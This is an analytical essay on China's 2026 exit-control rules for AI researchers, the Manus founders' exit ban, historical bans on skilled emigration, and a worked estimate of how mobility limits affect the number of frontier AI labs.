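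Order 841 governs people's movement across China's border. Premier Li Qiang signed it in July, and it took effect on 15 September. Many of its 19 articles deal with matters such as safety warnings for tourists, false visa applications and emigration agents. Article 4, the most important for AI researchers, sets out three grounds on which officials can ban a Chinese citizen from leaving. The table lists them, using the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

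| Ground for an exit ban | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The person has served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| The person has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A central government department, or the person's provincial government after diplomats or others verify the facts | Six months to three years from the person's return to China |
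| The person has broken rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central government department | No limit given |

The technology ground for an exit ban is the one most likely to affect an AI researcher. It requires both a breach of the rules and a possible danger to security, but not a conviction. A ban on this ground could also last longer than the three-year maximum for the others.

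A researcher could break the technology rules without taking any files. Song and Guan tell companies to consider whether a conversation, a portable device or remote access to a system could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. Someone who explained a controlled training method to a friend in Singapore might be breaking the rules. Treating a conversation as a transfer extends export control to what people know, as the American rules on deemed exports do.

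Article 6 of the order requires the department that imposes a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. The department need not do so if this could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Song and Guan describe the notice as coming before the ban, though the article does not require this. Border officers then tell the traveller only what the department's instructions contain.

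A researcher might therefore learn of a ban at the airport and never find out what they are supposed to have done, which would make the ban very hard to challenge. Officials already treat advanced AI work as a matter of national security, so the exception could apply to most of the AI researchers they ban.

China could ban people from leaving long before Order 841. Article 12 of its Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets central government departments stop a citizen whose departure may endanger national security or interests, even if the person has broken no rule. This power is better suited than Order 841 to keeping researchers in the country because of what they know.

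### Can China stop someone leaving because they work at an AI lab?

Song and Guan read Order 841 as forbidding officials from stopping anyone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, and they write that it creates no new system of exit approval. But Bloomberg's sources say officials choose who needs approval to leave based on the work they do.

Both accounts can be right, because the reported approvals seem to operate outside the order. Writing about public officials, Song and Guan distinguish an employer's internal approvals and custody of passports from a formal exit ban. An official who travels without permission has usually committed only a disciplinary offence, and border officers enforce a ban only when a competent authority has formally decided on one and notified them. If the same distinction applies at private companies, a DeepSeek engineer who can't fly abroad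 because High-Flyer holds their passport isn't under an exit ban.

Song and Guan's reading may also offer less protection than it seems to. It concerns people whom officials accuse of breaking technology rules. Under the 2013 law, a department could decide, based mostly on an engineer's job, that the engineer's departure would endanger national interests. That would still be a decision about an individual, even if the department then decided the same about all of their colleagues.

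Informal approval lets officials restrict travel without showing that anyone broke a rule, and tighten or relax the system without publishing anything. For researchers it is probably worse than a formal ban, because there may be no written decision to appeal. The Next Web calls it an exit ban applied "informally and without judicial review". But the system depends on people handing over their passports and coming back, so it does little about a researcher who is already abroad and decides to stay.

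### Beijing's reasons and the human-rights objection

The government has explained Order 841 only in general terms. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) lists its aims as standardising border procedures, protecting travellers' rights and safeguarding national sovereignty, security and development interests. The reported reasons for the informal approvals come mostly from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

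Those reasons are plausible. A senior engineer who accepted one of the huge pay packages from an American company would take a Chinese lab's methods with them. The fear of detention also has a precedent. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States, and she could not go home for almost three years. The United States has also acted on fears of losing technical knowledge, through its deemed-export rules and its detention of Qian Xuesen.

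The main objection to these exit controls is that people have a right to leave their own country. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects this right and allows exceptions only if they are set out in law and necessary for a purpose such as national security. China signed the covenant in 1998 but never ratified it, so the treaty doesn't fully bind it. The United Nations committee that interprets the covenant addressed a very similar case in 1999, saying that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets.

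By that standard, the informal approvals are worse than Order 841. The order is at least a published law with stated grounds, although Pandey (2026), in *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans*, reports that analysts worry about how broad it is. The approvals have no clear legal basis that researchers can read. Other governments also put conditions on foreign travel by people who handle secrets, but those people usually accept the conditions when they take the job. Many engineers at DeepSeek and Alibaba joined a private company before any such conditions applied to them.

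Controls on researchers' families are the hardest to defend, because they restrict relatives who pose no risk themselves, including young children, in order to influence the researcher. They are probably meant to stop a family from settling abroad ahead of the researcher, and to give any researcher who does travel a reason to come back. That might work well.

Order 841 has also worried people who have nothing to do with AI. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes a Beijing resident who began to panic when social media filled with warnings about 15 September. Foreign businesses were alarmed too. Most of these people probably have little to fear from Article 4, but its wording makes that hard to tell.

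### The Manus case

Manus is the best-documented case of China using an exit ban against AI founders. The company makes an agent, a program that does tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports on its own. Manus isn't a frontier lab, and it launched the agent in March 2025 using other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Chinese state media and analysts still hailed it as a possible successor to DeepSeek.

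Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the spring of 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture firm. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), registering there let the company get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms. American policy therefore contributed to Manus's departure from China, which the Chinese government later acted to reverse.

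Meta announced at the end of December 2025 that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion, and Chinese regulators soon began to investigate. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, summoned two of the founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within the country.

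The Financial Times first reported the founders' exit ban on 25 March, citing people with knowledge of the matter. A day later, a foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of it, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). The reports do not name the law behind the ban. It can't have been Order 841, which did not exist yet, so the founders' case shows that the government could already bar people from leaving without it.

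In late April the commission ordered the companies to undo the sale, even though the buyer was American and Manus was by then a Singapore company. Meta said the deal had complied fully with the law. Dylan Loh, a political scientist at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, saw the decision as a signal that Beijing would do more to stop talent, data and capital from leaking out of strategic industries (NTU, *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus*, 2026).

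Separating Meta and Manus took more than three months. Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems at the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that Manus's founders were then looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. By July the Chinese technology group Tencent was discussing a purchase with some of Manus's original investors, at a price of at least $2 billion. Tencent would become the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Become Manus’ Largest Shareholder Amid Beijing’s Order* (2026), though later reports said it would not have control.

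On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It told some users that it would delete whatever they had created with the product since Meta took over on 29 December, "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". A few days later the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the founders' travel ban. Xiao had told staff that he expected to return to Singapore soon, according to 信報's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. No one has publicly confirmed that officials have lifted the ban, but the timing suggests that they used it to make sure the sale was reversed.

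By early September, the original founders were running Manus as an independent company, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). In October, it was back in the Chinese market with a $500 million funding round, according to Yu's *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (2026).

Undoing Meta's purchase of Manus did not change the number of frontier labs, but it made Manus an independent AI company again and took a team of agent developers away from an American frontier lab. Governments can therefore preserve independent companies by blocking takeovers. However, founders of similar companies may be less willing to start in China if they expect Beijing to veto a sale even after they have left.

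### What the controls have changed so far

China has clearly delayed or prevented some travel. Beyond that, the best evidence of changed behaviour concerns where companies register. The Next Web reports that several Chinese AI startups, including Moonshot AI, were considering moving their legal home from overseas back to mainland China. They were considering this partly because of the Manus decision and partly because companies registered offshore expected to find it harder to list their shares in China. The report also describes moves under consideration rather than completed ones.

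China changed its investment rules at about the same time, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the travel controls. In late April 2026 the planning commission and other agencies told leading AI companies, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, to reject American investment unless they had clearance. If fewer Chinese founders set up companies abroad in 2027, that could be because they can't travel, because they can't take foreign investment, or because what happened to Manus deterred them.

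No one has measured how many researchers would have left China without the controls, but the number may be small. Before most of these restrictions began, more than half of DeepSeek's known authors had worked only at Chinese institutions, and some of the best-known recent moves were from American companies to Chinese ones. A lab that keeps nearly all its staff after taking their passports might have kept them anyway.

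The controls also do little to stop a team from leaving one Chinese lab to start another. A DeepSeek researcher who wants to found a company in Hangzhou has to deal with a non-compete and find investors, but does not need permission to leave the country. Requiring exit approval therefore makes Chinese spinouts more likely to be based in China, but not much harder to start unless the founders need foreign money or colleagues.

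### What analysts expect to happen next

Bloomberg's report on families predicts that ambitious people may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. This is persuasive because only people whom officials already consider important need approval to go, so leaving is easiest before officials notice someone. The lead engineer on a major training run is probably on a list, while a 22-year-old leaving for a doctorate in Zurich probably isn't.

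If people respond in this way, the controls would protect what China's labs know today but leave them with fewer staff in the future. Young people who leave take little tacit knowledge with them, but they may learn to train frontier models at a foreign lab and then start companies abroad. China would not see that loss for several years. Founders might also incorporate in Singapore from the start, whereas Manus moved there after it had a product. Once their companies became valuable, they would still have to avoid trips home, because they could lose their freedom to travel, as Xiao and Ji did when they went to a meeting in Beijing.

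Chinese researchers abroad also have a new reason not to go back. Someone who returns to run a team at Alibaba may have to ask permission for every later trip, and perhaps for a spouse's. Nusca thinks these measures could make it harder for Chinese companies to attract and keep the best people. He quotes Damien Ma, who directs the Carnegie Endowment's China centre, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks". heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* likewise warns that the policy could backfire.

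The risk is greatest for people who are still Chinese citizens. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese-born researcher who has become an American citizen enters China as a foreigner, Song and Guan explain. Article 4's exit bans apply only to Chinese citizens, though China can stop foreigners from leaving on other grounds, such as an unresolved court case. A Chinese engineer in California who has spent years waiting for a green card is still covered by Article 4, so even visiting their parents in China could now seem risky.

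China could easily lose more by deterring returnees than it gains by stopping people from leaving. If exit controls had deterred five of the ten returnees in the Carnegie study, China would have needed to stop five equally good people from leaving to make up for the loss. It would have needed to stop more if one of the five deterred was Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin.

Some researchers will return to China despite the exit controls. Chinese labs offer senior jobs, large budgets and work at or near the frontier, while visa delays and talk of banning foreign staff have made the United States less attractive. Researchers who plan to spend the rest of their careers in China may not much mind needing permission to travel abroad. Those who want to keep the option of working in either China or another country are the most likely to stay away, and they also have the most useful foreign contacts.

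Exit approval could also keep Chinese researchers away from international conferences, where they meet collaborators and learn about work before it is published. The Next Web expects the controls to complicate international collaboration, which has been a strength of Chinese research. AI Tool Briefing argues that Beijing may accept this because Chinese labs can still read the published methods, while American companies lose a chance to recruit. Neither source gives attendance figures. A drop in attendance would be hard to attribute to the exit controls, because many Chinese researchers already miss conferences in the United States when they can't get a visa in time.

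Conferences in countries that admit Chinese visitors easily, such as Singapore, would offer a cleaner test. If researchers from Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped appearing there while those from Chinese universities with looser travel rules kept coming, exit approval would be the most likely explanation. Repeating the Carnegie study could test whether exit controls also deter researchers from returning to China, but it would have to account for American policy, which has been giving Chinese researchers more reasons to leave the United States over the same period.

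## Did earlier bans on the departure of skilled people work?

Governments have kept skilled people from leaving when they controlled every way out and could punish those who asked to go. The Soviet Union did this for decades, and so did East Germany after it closed the border in Berlin in 1961. Britain tried for more than a century to stop skilled workers from emigrating and largely failed. In one famous case, a single emigrant was enough to start a spinning industry abroad. A country that wants to keep its AI methods at home could lose them in the same way, although a method that goes out of date in a year needs protecting for less time than a spinning machine did.

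### Britain's ban on emigrating artisans, 1719 to 1824

In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to entice skilled workers in wool, metal, clockmaking and other trades to practise or teach their craft abroad. A first offence carried a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. A later law raised the penalty to £500 per worker and a year in prison, according to Adam Smith's account of the laws, which Bibliomania reproduces.

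Workers who had already left faced penalties too, under terms printed in the Gazette, the government's official newspaper. A British diplomat could warn them to come home within six months. Those who stayed away lost any land and goods they had in Britain, could no longer inherit anything there, and became foreigners in law.

Most other people could emigrate freely, so port officials had to work out each passenger's occupation. Samuel Slater had served an apprenticeship of more than six years at a Derbyshire cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. In 1789, aged 21, he sailed for New York, reportedly posing as a farm labourer, and took no drawings or models that could have revealed his trade.

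Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had money, local craftsmen and some spinning machines that did not work properly. He offered Slater all the profits beyond the interest on the cost of the machines. Slater rebuilt them largely from memory and had a water-powered mill running by December 1790. Americans had built 87 cotton mills by the end of 1809, according to a count by Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin. People who had worked with Slater started some of them.

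In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the British effort, and found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. Some emigrants seem to have lied under oath, though few such cases are on record. Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, told his mother in 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he got away without taking a false oath. He replied with a line from a satirical poem that blames whoever imposes an oath.

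*Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's research, describes smugglers who loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. It also describes how technical knowledge passed from individual artisans to small teams of specialists, with much of it later built into machine tools. Stopping people at the ports therefore protected less and less of it. Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept some restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843.

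The laws may still have delayed Britain's rivals. Slater's mill opened 19 years after Arkwright's first water-powered one, and *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* documents that France had to keep recruiting British workers throughout the century. But distance and a shortage of capital also held America back, and nobody counted the artisans who stayed in Britain because of the law.

### East Germany before and after the Wall

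East Germany began fencing off its border with West Germany in May 1952, and from 1954 people who crossed without papers risked up to three years in prison (Görtemaker 2024, *Republikflucht und Ausreisen*). But anyone could still take a train from East to West Berlin and fly on from there. West Germany treated the arrivals as fellow citizens. About 2.7 million people left through Berlin or across the border between 1949 and August 1961 (German History in Documents and Images, *Refugee Movement (1950–1963)*).

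Many of the people who left East Germany were hard to replace. Time's *The Bone in Russia's Throat*, written weeks before the Berlin Wall went up, reported that more than 16,000 engineers had left since 1954, along with 5,107 doctors, dentists and vets in six years. At one hydraulic-equipment plant in Saxony, 17 top engineers left together and took all the blueprints.

On 13 August 1961 the East German government closed the route through Berlin. The table shows how sharply departures fell. The totals come from *Deutsch-deutsche Übersiedlungsstatistik (1961–1990)* and the escape figures from *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)*, both in the archive German History in Documents and Images.

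| Year | Moved from East to West Germany | Escaped through the fortified border |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 331,400 | – |
| 1960 | 199,200 | – |
| 1962 | 21,400 | 5,761 |
| 1970 | 17,500 | 901 |
| 1985 | 24,900 | 160 |
| 1989 | 343,900 | – |

Departures from East Germany fell by 89% between 1960 and 1962, and the state chose many of those who left afterwards. Görtemaker counts about 605,000 emigrants from 1961 to 1988. Roughly 400,000 of them left legally, mostly old-age and disability pensioners, whose departure did little harm to the economy. West Germany bought the release of about 35,000 others from East German prisons. Only about 40,000 people got through the border fortifications.

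The Berlin Wall Foundation's *Flight & Division* describes the legal emigrants differently. It counts 787,000 people who reached the West between the building of the Wall and its fall in November 1989, about 570,000 of whom had persistently demanded permission. The accounts differ partly because this count includes most of 1989, but it also suggests that people of working age could sometimes persuade the government to let them leave by applying persistently.

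The state rarely needed the courts to discourage people who applied to leave. Applicants risked their careers and their access to education, and the secret police spied on them and pressed them to reconsider. Between 1977 and 1989, 92,900 people withdrew their applications. Görtemaker's team examined 8,843 cases, mostly applications to leave but also failed escapes, in seven mainly rural districts. Courts imposed prison sentences in 134 of these cases, or 1.5%.

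The border was also deadly. Some estimates put the deaths at fewer than 200 at the Wall and around 1,100 at the border between the two states, but estimates differ according to whom they include.

East Germany's ban also relied on its allies to guard their own borders. In 1989 thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary to Austria, and the Wall fell that November. Keeping its engineers for 28 years did not make East Germany a technological leader. When it presented a prototype one-megabit memory chip in 1988, Japanese companies had been selling such chips for about two years.

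### Soviet exit visas and the education tax

Soviet citizens needed an exit visa to leave, and most could not realistically hope to get one. Jews who wanted to move to Israel were the largest exception from 1971, when the government relaxed its quotas as relations with the West improved. Applicants had to tell their employers, and colleagues then discussed the case at staff and union meetings, according to The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration*. Officials refused many applicants who had worked in military industry or were prominent scientists. Those refused, known as "refuseniks", often lost their jobs and became a warning to others. They eventually numbered about 11,000, according to ADST's *A Crack in the Iron Curtain* (2016).

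In August 1972 the government also began charging graduates for their education if they left for a non-socialist country. The Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a history by a former activist, gives the basic charge as 4,500 to 12,000 roubles, depending on the degree, with thousands more for a doctorate. Young engineers and scientists earned 100 to 120 roubles a month, so the basic charge was roughly three to ten years' pay.

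The Soviet government stopped collecting the tax after seven months because of American pressure, without repealing the law. In March 1973 Senator Henry Jackson formally introduced an amendment to deny trade benefits to countries that restricted emigration. Four days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to the Politburo that the tax was endangering relations with the United States for very little money. In 1972, 912 graduates had paid 4.4 million roubles.

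Scientists still could not leave freely after the tax ended, because officials could refuse a visa however much the applicant was willing to pay. At the same meeting, the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, said that the country should not release people it wanted to keep. Brezhnev agreed that this included mid-level specialists as well as leading academics.

A KGB study found that the roughly 25,500 Soviet Jews who received exit visas in 1972 included 2,840 graduates (11%) and only 26 people with doctorates. Visa refusals only partly explain these low numbers, because many educated people had not applied. For every 1,000 Jews in Georgia, 261 left between 1970 and 1972, but in the Moscow area only six in every 1,000 applied. Applicants in Russia and the relatives they left behind also faced more public humiliation than those in Georgia.

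The rise in emigration after the Soviet Union loosened its controls suggests how much they had restricted it. The government let out 914 Jews in 1986 and 186,815 in 1990. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) traced 12,224 Soviet mathematicians and found that 1,051 emigrated after the collapse, 336 of them to the United States. About a tenth as many had reached the United States earlier, mostly around 1980. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the ban's effect, because the economic crisis of the 1990s gave scientists new reasons to leave.

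Most of the mathematicians stayed, but those who left had published more and been cited more than average. By Borjas and Doran's figures, the emigrants were 8.6% of the group but had written about 15% of its papers between 1978 and 1991, and those papers received roughly 30% of the citations. The citation share probably overstates how much of the country's best work they had done, because some of the citations came after they had moved and become better known in the West.

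### What did the arrivals do for their new countries?

The Soviet mathematicians brought new ideas to the United States but also took jobs and journal space from Americans. The two countries had specialised in different areas during decades of isolation. Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper on statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare two groups of Americans before and after 1992, those whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet specialities and those whose work did not.

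American mathematicians whose fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than those whose fields were unrelated to it. Over 17 years, that is 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output of 6.8. Few matched it that closely, and a mathematician with a correlation of 0.3 with the Soviet pattern would have lost about 0.7 papers, or 10%. The Americans most exposed to the competition also wrote fewer highly influential papers and were more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss, so the total output of American mathematics grew little, if at all.

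Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, found a much larger gain from chemists who fled the Nazis. The German government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors, in April 1933 and extended the dismissals to Austria in 1938. The researchers identified 535 academic chemists in the two countries. Ninety-three lost their posts, and 26 of the 93 went on to work in the United States.

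The researchers divided chemical invention into 166 patent classes. American inventors' patents rose by 31% in the 60 classes where the émigrés held patents, relative to the 106 classes where only other German-speaking chemists did. But the émigrés might have ended up in unusually good or bad fields, which could bias this comparison. Anti-Semitism, for example, kept them out of some of the most promising jobs. The researchers therefore used the fields that the dismissed chemists had worked in before 1933 to predict where the émigrés would be active, and this raised the estimate to 71%. The estimated effect shrinks when they allow for each class's existing trend, so the true gain may be smaller.

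The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Borjas and Doran looked mainly at established mathematicians competing for a limited number of university posts. Moser and colleagues also found no sign that the émigrés made established inventors more productive. The gain they found came from people who entered the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. AI companies can add jobs much faster than mathematics departments could in the 1990s, so the study of chemists is probably the better guide, though new arrivals at a lab would still compete for scarce computing power.

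Neither group escaped by overcoming an exit ban, and the receiving country's gain need not equal the other country's loss. But Moser and colleagues cite Fabian Waldinger's finding that research output fell substantially and stayed low at the German universities that dismissed scientists. The scientists who remained did not become less productive, but their departments hired weaker people afterwards. An exit ban that kept such people in their posts might therefore protect a country's future recruitment as well as its secrets.

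### Why some bans held

Control of the whole border made the biggest difference. East Germany threatened people with prison for leaving throughout the late 1950s and still lost well over 100,000 a year, because they could cross into West Berlin. The Wall closed that route, and departures fell by almost 90% within a year.

Penalties alone were therefore not enough, but they made a closed border more effective by discouraging people from applying to leave. East Germany also often made people leave a spouse or child at home when it let them travel, though some travellers stayed in the West anyway. The British threat to an emigrant's inheritance was much weaker, especially for a young worker who expected to inherit little.

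Higher pay abroad gave people a reason to leave but did not help them cross closed borders. West German living standards pulled further ahead of East Germany's after 1961, yet escapes across the border kept falling until the mid-1980s. Foreign money was more effective when the government accepted payment for letting people leave, as East Germany did with prisoners.

The number of people needed to carry the knowledge determines whether a ban can fail when only a few get out. Suppose 50 people know how to do something, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting out despite a ban. Another country has a 99% chance of getting the knowledge if it needs only one of them, 57% if it needs five, and about 2% if it needs ten. America needed only Slater, because Brown had already assembled nearly everything else. When colleagues leave together, as the 17 hydraulic engineers did, a single lapse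 in enforcement can let out even a large team.

### Are AI researchers easier or harder to keep in?

A foreign company that already trains large models could learn something useful from one recruit, but starting a new lab usually takes several people. An exit ban is therefore better at stopping a team from founding a lab abroad than at stopping a particular method from reaching an existing one. The ban also protects less if the foreign company is ahead. America had no working mill like Arkwright's when Slater arrived. A Chinese engineer who joins OpenAI today brings skill and perhaps a few new tricks, but the lab already knows how to train frontier models.

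A purely financial barrier would not stop AI researchers from leaving, because AI pay is so high. A Soviet-style charge of ten years' salary would be $4 million for a researcher who earns $400,000, which is small compared with the pay packages Meta has reportedly offered. Only an outright refusal to let researchers leave, which China's present system of exit approval allows, could keep them from accepting offers that large.

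Exit bans don't restrict access to published papers or openly released models, but the Soviet case suggests that publication is sometimes a poor substitute for contact. English translations of many Soviet journals were available during the Cold War, but American mathematicians seem to have neglected them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the share of their citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled. Even for papers from before the collapse, citations rose about 40% relative to their earlier trend. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years until he found that a Soviet visitor knew the relevant work.

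This matters less in AI, because Chinese labs publish many of their papers in English and anyone can download their open models and test them within hours. The knowledge left to protect is mostly unpublished know-how, which people can pass on without travelling. To limit such exchanges, the Soviet government opened international mail and required permission for every publication abroad. Victor Kac, a mathematician who left in 1977, had to publish work with his former supervisor in Moscow under Italian pseudonyms. A government that wanted to keep an AI lab's know-how in the country today would have to monitor video calls and private messages as well as travel.

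An exit ban has a better chance of working in a field that changes quickly. Arkwright's machines were still worth copying 20 years after he patented them, so Britain had to stop every capable emigrant for decades. AI methods become outdated much faster, so delaying an engineer by a year or two could protect a lab's current lead. The engineer's judgement about how to run large experiments would stay useful for longer, so they would still be valuable to a foreign employer after the delay.

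## If researchers moved less, would there be fewer frontier labs?

There would probably be only slightly fewer frontier labs if researchers moved less. Restrictions on movement reduce the number of teams that try to start a lab, but most teams that try never reach the frontier. On one set of rough assumptions, a rule that blocks almost a fifth of founding teams would result in one fewer frontier lab worldwide every 22 years. The country that imposes the rule could lose twice as many, because some blocked teams would start their labs elsewhere.

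### A worked example

To estimate how many new frontier labs appear each year, multiply the number of teams that leave existing labs by the share that raise enough money, then by the share of those that reach the frontier. With purely illustrative numbers:

50 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.5

That is one new frontier lab every two years. The 50 is close to the actual rate at which neolabs have appeared, since Leonis Capital counted 119 from 2024 onwards. The 0.2 is the share with enough money for several years of large-scale training, and most neolabs have far less than that. The 0.05 is nearly a guess. None of the six best-known new labs had reached the frontier by December 2026, but all six would fail 74% of the time if each had a 5% chance, and still 26% of the time if each had a 20% chance.

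Now suppose that 60% of the 50 teams each year, or 30 teams, need a foreign-born founder. That is roughly the share of leading American AI startups that have one. A new rule blocks 30% of those 30 teams, or nine a year. Half of the nine find another founder or move abroad, so 4.5 teams are lost. That is 9% of the 50, so the number of new frontier labs falls from 0.5 to about 0.46 a year.

That fall would be too small to detect in the data. Over ten years, the expected number of labs would drop from 5 to 4.55, while chance alone could easily move the total by two in either direction.

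The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rule in place, so each result compares with 0.46.

| Assumption (starting value) | Lower value | Labs a year | Higher value | Labs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams leaving each year (50) | 25 | 0.23 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Share well funded (20%) | 10% | 0.23 | 40% | 0.91 |
| Share of those reaching the frontier (5%) | 1% | 0.09 | 20% | 1.82 |
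| Share needing a foreign-born founder (60%) | 40% | 0.47 | 80% | 0.44 |
| Share of those teams blocked (30%) | 10% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Share of blocked teams that carry on (50%) | 0% | 0.41 | 80% | 0.48 |

Halving any of the first three numbers halves the result. The share reaching the frontier matters most because it is the least certain: the top of its plausible range is 20 times the bottom. The three immigration numbers matter much less. If 80% of teams needed a foreign-born founder, the rule blocked 60% of those teams and none of the blocked teams carried on, the result would still be 0.26 labs a year.

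The calculation treats blocked teams as average, which they may not be. If teams with a foreign-born founder were twice as likely as others to be well funded, they would make up 75% of the well-funded teams, and the loss would rise from 9% to 11%. But researchers who can raise $1 billion can usually get an extraordinary-ability visa. If the rule blocked only 10% of the teams that would have been well funded, the loss would be 3%. So 9% is probably too high for a lottery or a fee. It could be too low for exit controls, because officials apply those to the most valuable people.

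A lasting restriction would also shrink the pool of potential founders, since most immigrant founders seem to have arrived as students. If the number of teams eventually fell from 50 to 40 as well, the result would be 0.36 labs a year. This gradual loss could have a larger effect than blocking founders directly.

### Money and computing power limit entry more than people do

The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final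 training of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. At that ratio, a lab planning one $500 million final run would need to spend about $5 billion on R&D computing in total.

Few new labs have raised that much. Denain and Wu assume that a chip comparable to Nvidia's H100 rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At those prices, $1 billion would rent 38,000 to 76,000 chips for a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. The new lab would have between 2% and 5% of that, with nothing left for salaries.

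The gap is also widening. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly but still triples each year. If a new lab took two years to train its first serious model, Anthropic's spending would grow sixteenfold in that time at the current pace, though that growth may well slow.

Chips are scarce even for customers who can pay. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year and still fall short of demand. In a shortage, suppliers have reason to favour customers who sign the largest contracts. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports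 that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030.

A new lab could avoid renting by building its own data centre, but Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt site at $38 billion, or 40% of the total the 119 neolabs have raised. Financing is easier for the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which uses Anthropic as its test case, concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

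AI labs spend less on staff than on computing. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on computing for research and $48 million on staff, according to Epoch AI. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million on the same items in the first half of that year. But a researcher can still be hard to replace, as David Silver presumably was for Ineffable Intelligence's investors.

These two Chinese companies have also stayed fairly close to the frontier while spending much less than OpenAI. In the roughly one-year periods that Denain and Wu examined, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million, which is 3% to 4% of what OpenAI spent in 2024. The cost of entry therefore depends heavily on whether "frontier lab" means a leader or a company some months behind.

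If money and chips are the scarce inputs, the 9% loss in the worked example is too high. Suppose investors will back ten teams a year, whoever applies. With the rule in place, about 45 teams instead of 50 compete for those ten places, and investors still fill all ten, though some go to weaker teams. If these replacements were half as likely to reach the frontier as the teams they replaced, the loss would be 4.5%.

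### One country's loss can be another's gain

The worked example counts labs worldwide. Governments usually care more about the number in their own country, which can change by a different amount or even in the opposite direction.

Of the nine blocked teams, 4.5 carry on. If they all regroup at home, the country loses 9% of its teams, the same as the world does. If they all move abroad, the country loses 18% and other countries gain 4.5 teams. If raising money were harder abroad, so that teams that moved were half as likely to be well funded, the world's loss would rise from 9% to 13.5%. A refused worker who joins a multinational's office abroad changes neither the country's number of teams nor the world's.

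An exit ban can raise the number of labs at home while lowering the world total. Suppose five teams a year would leave China to start labs abroad, and a ban stops them all. If three of the teams start labs in China instead and the other two stay in their jobs, China gains three labs, other countries lose five, and the world total falls by two. The three new labs might find it harder to pay for chips than they would have abroad. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. State investors can make up part of the difference.

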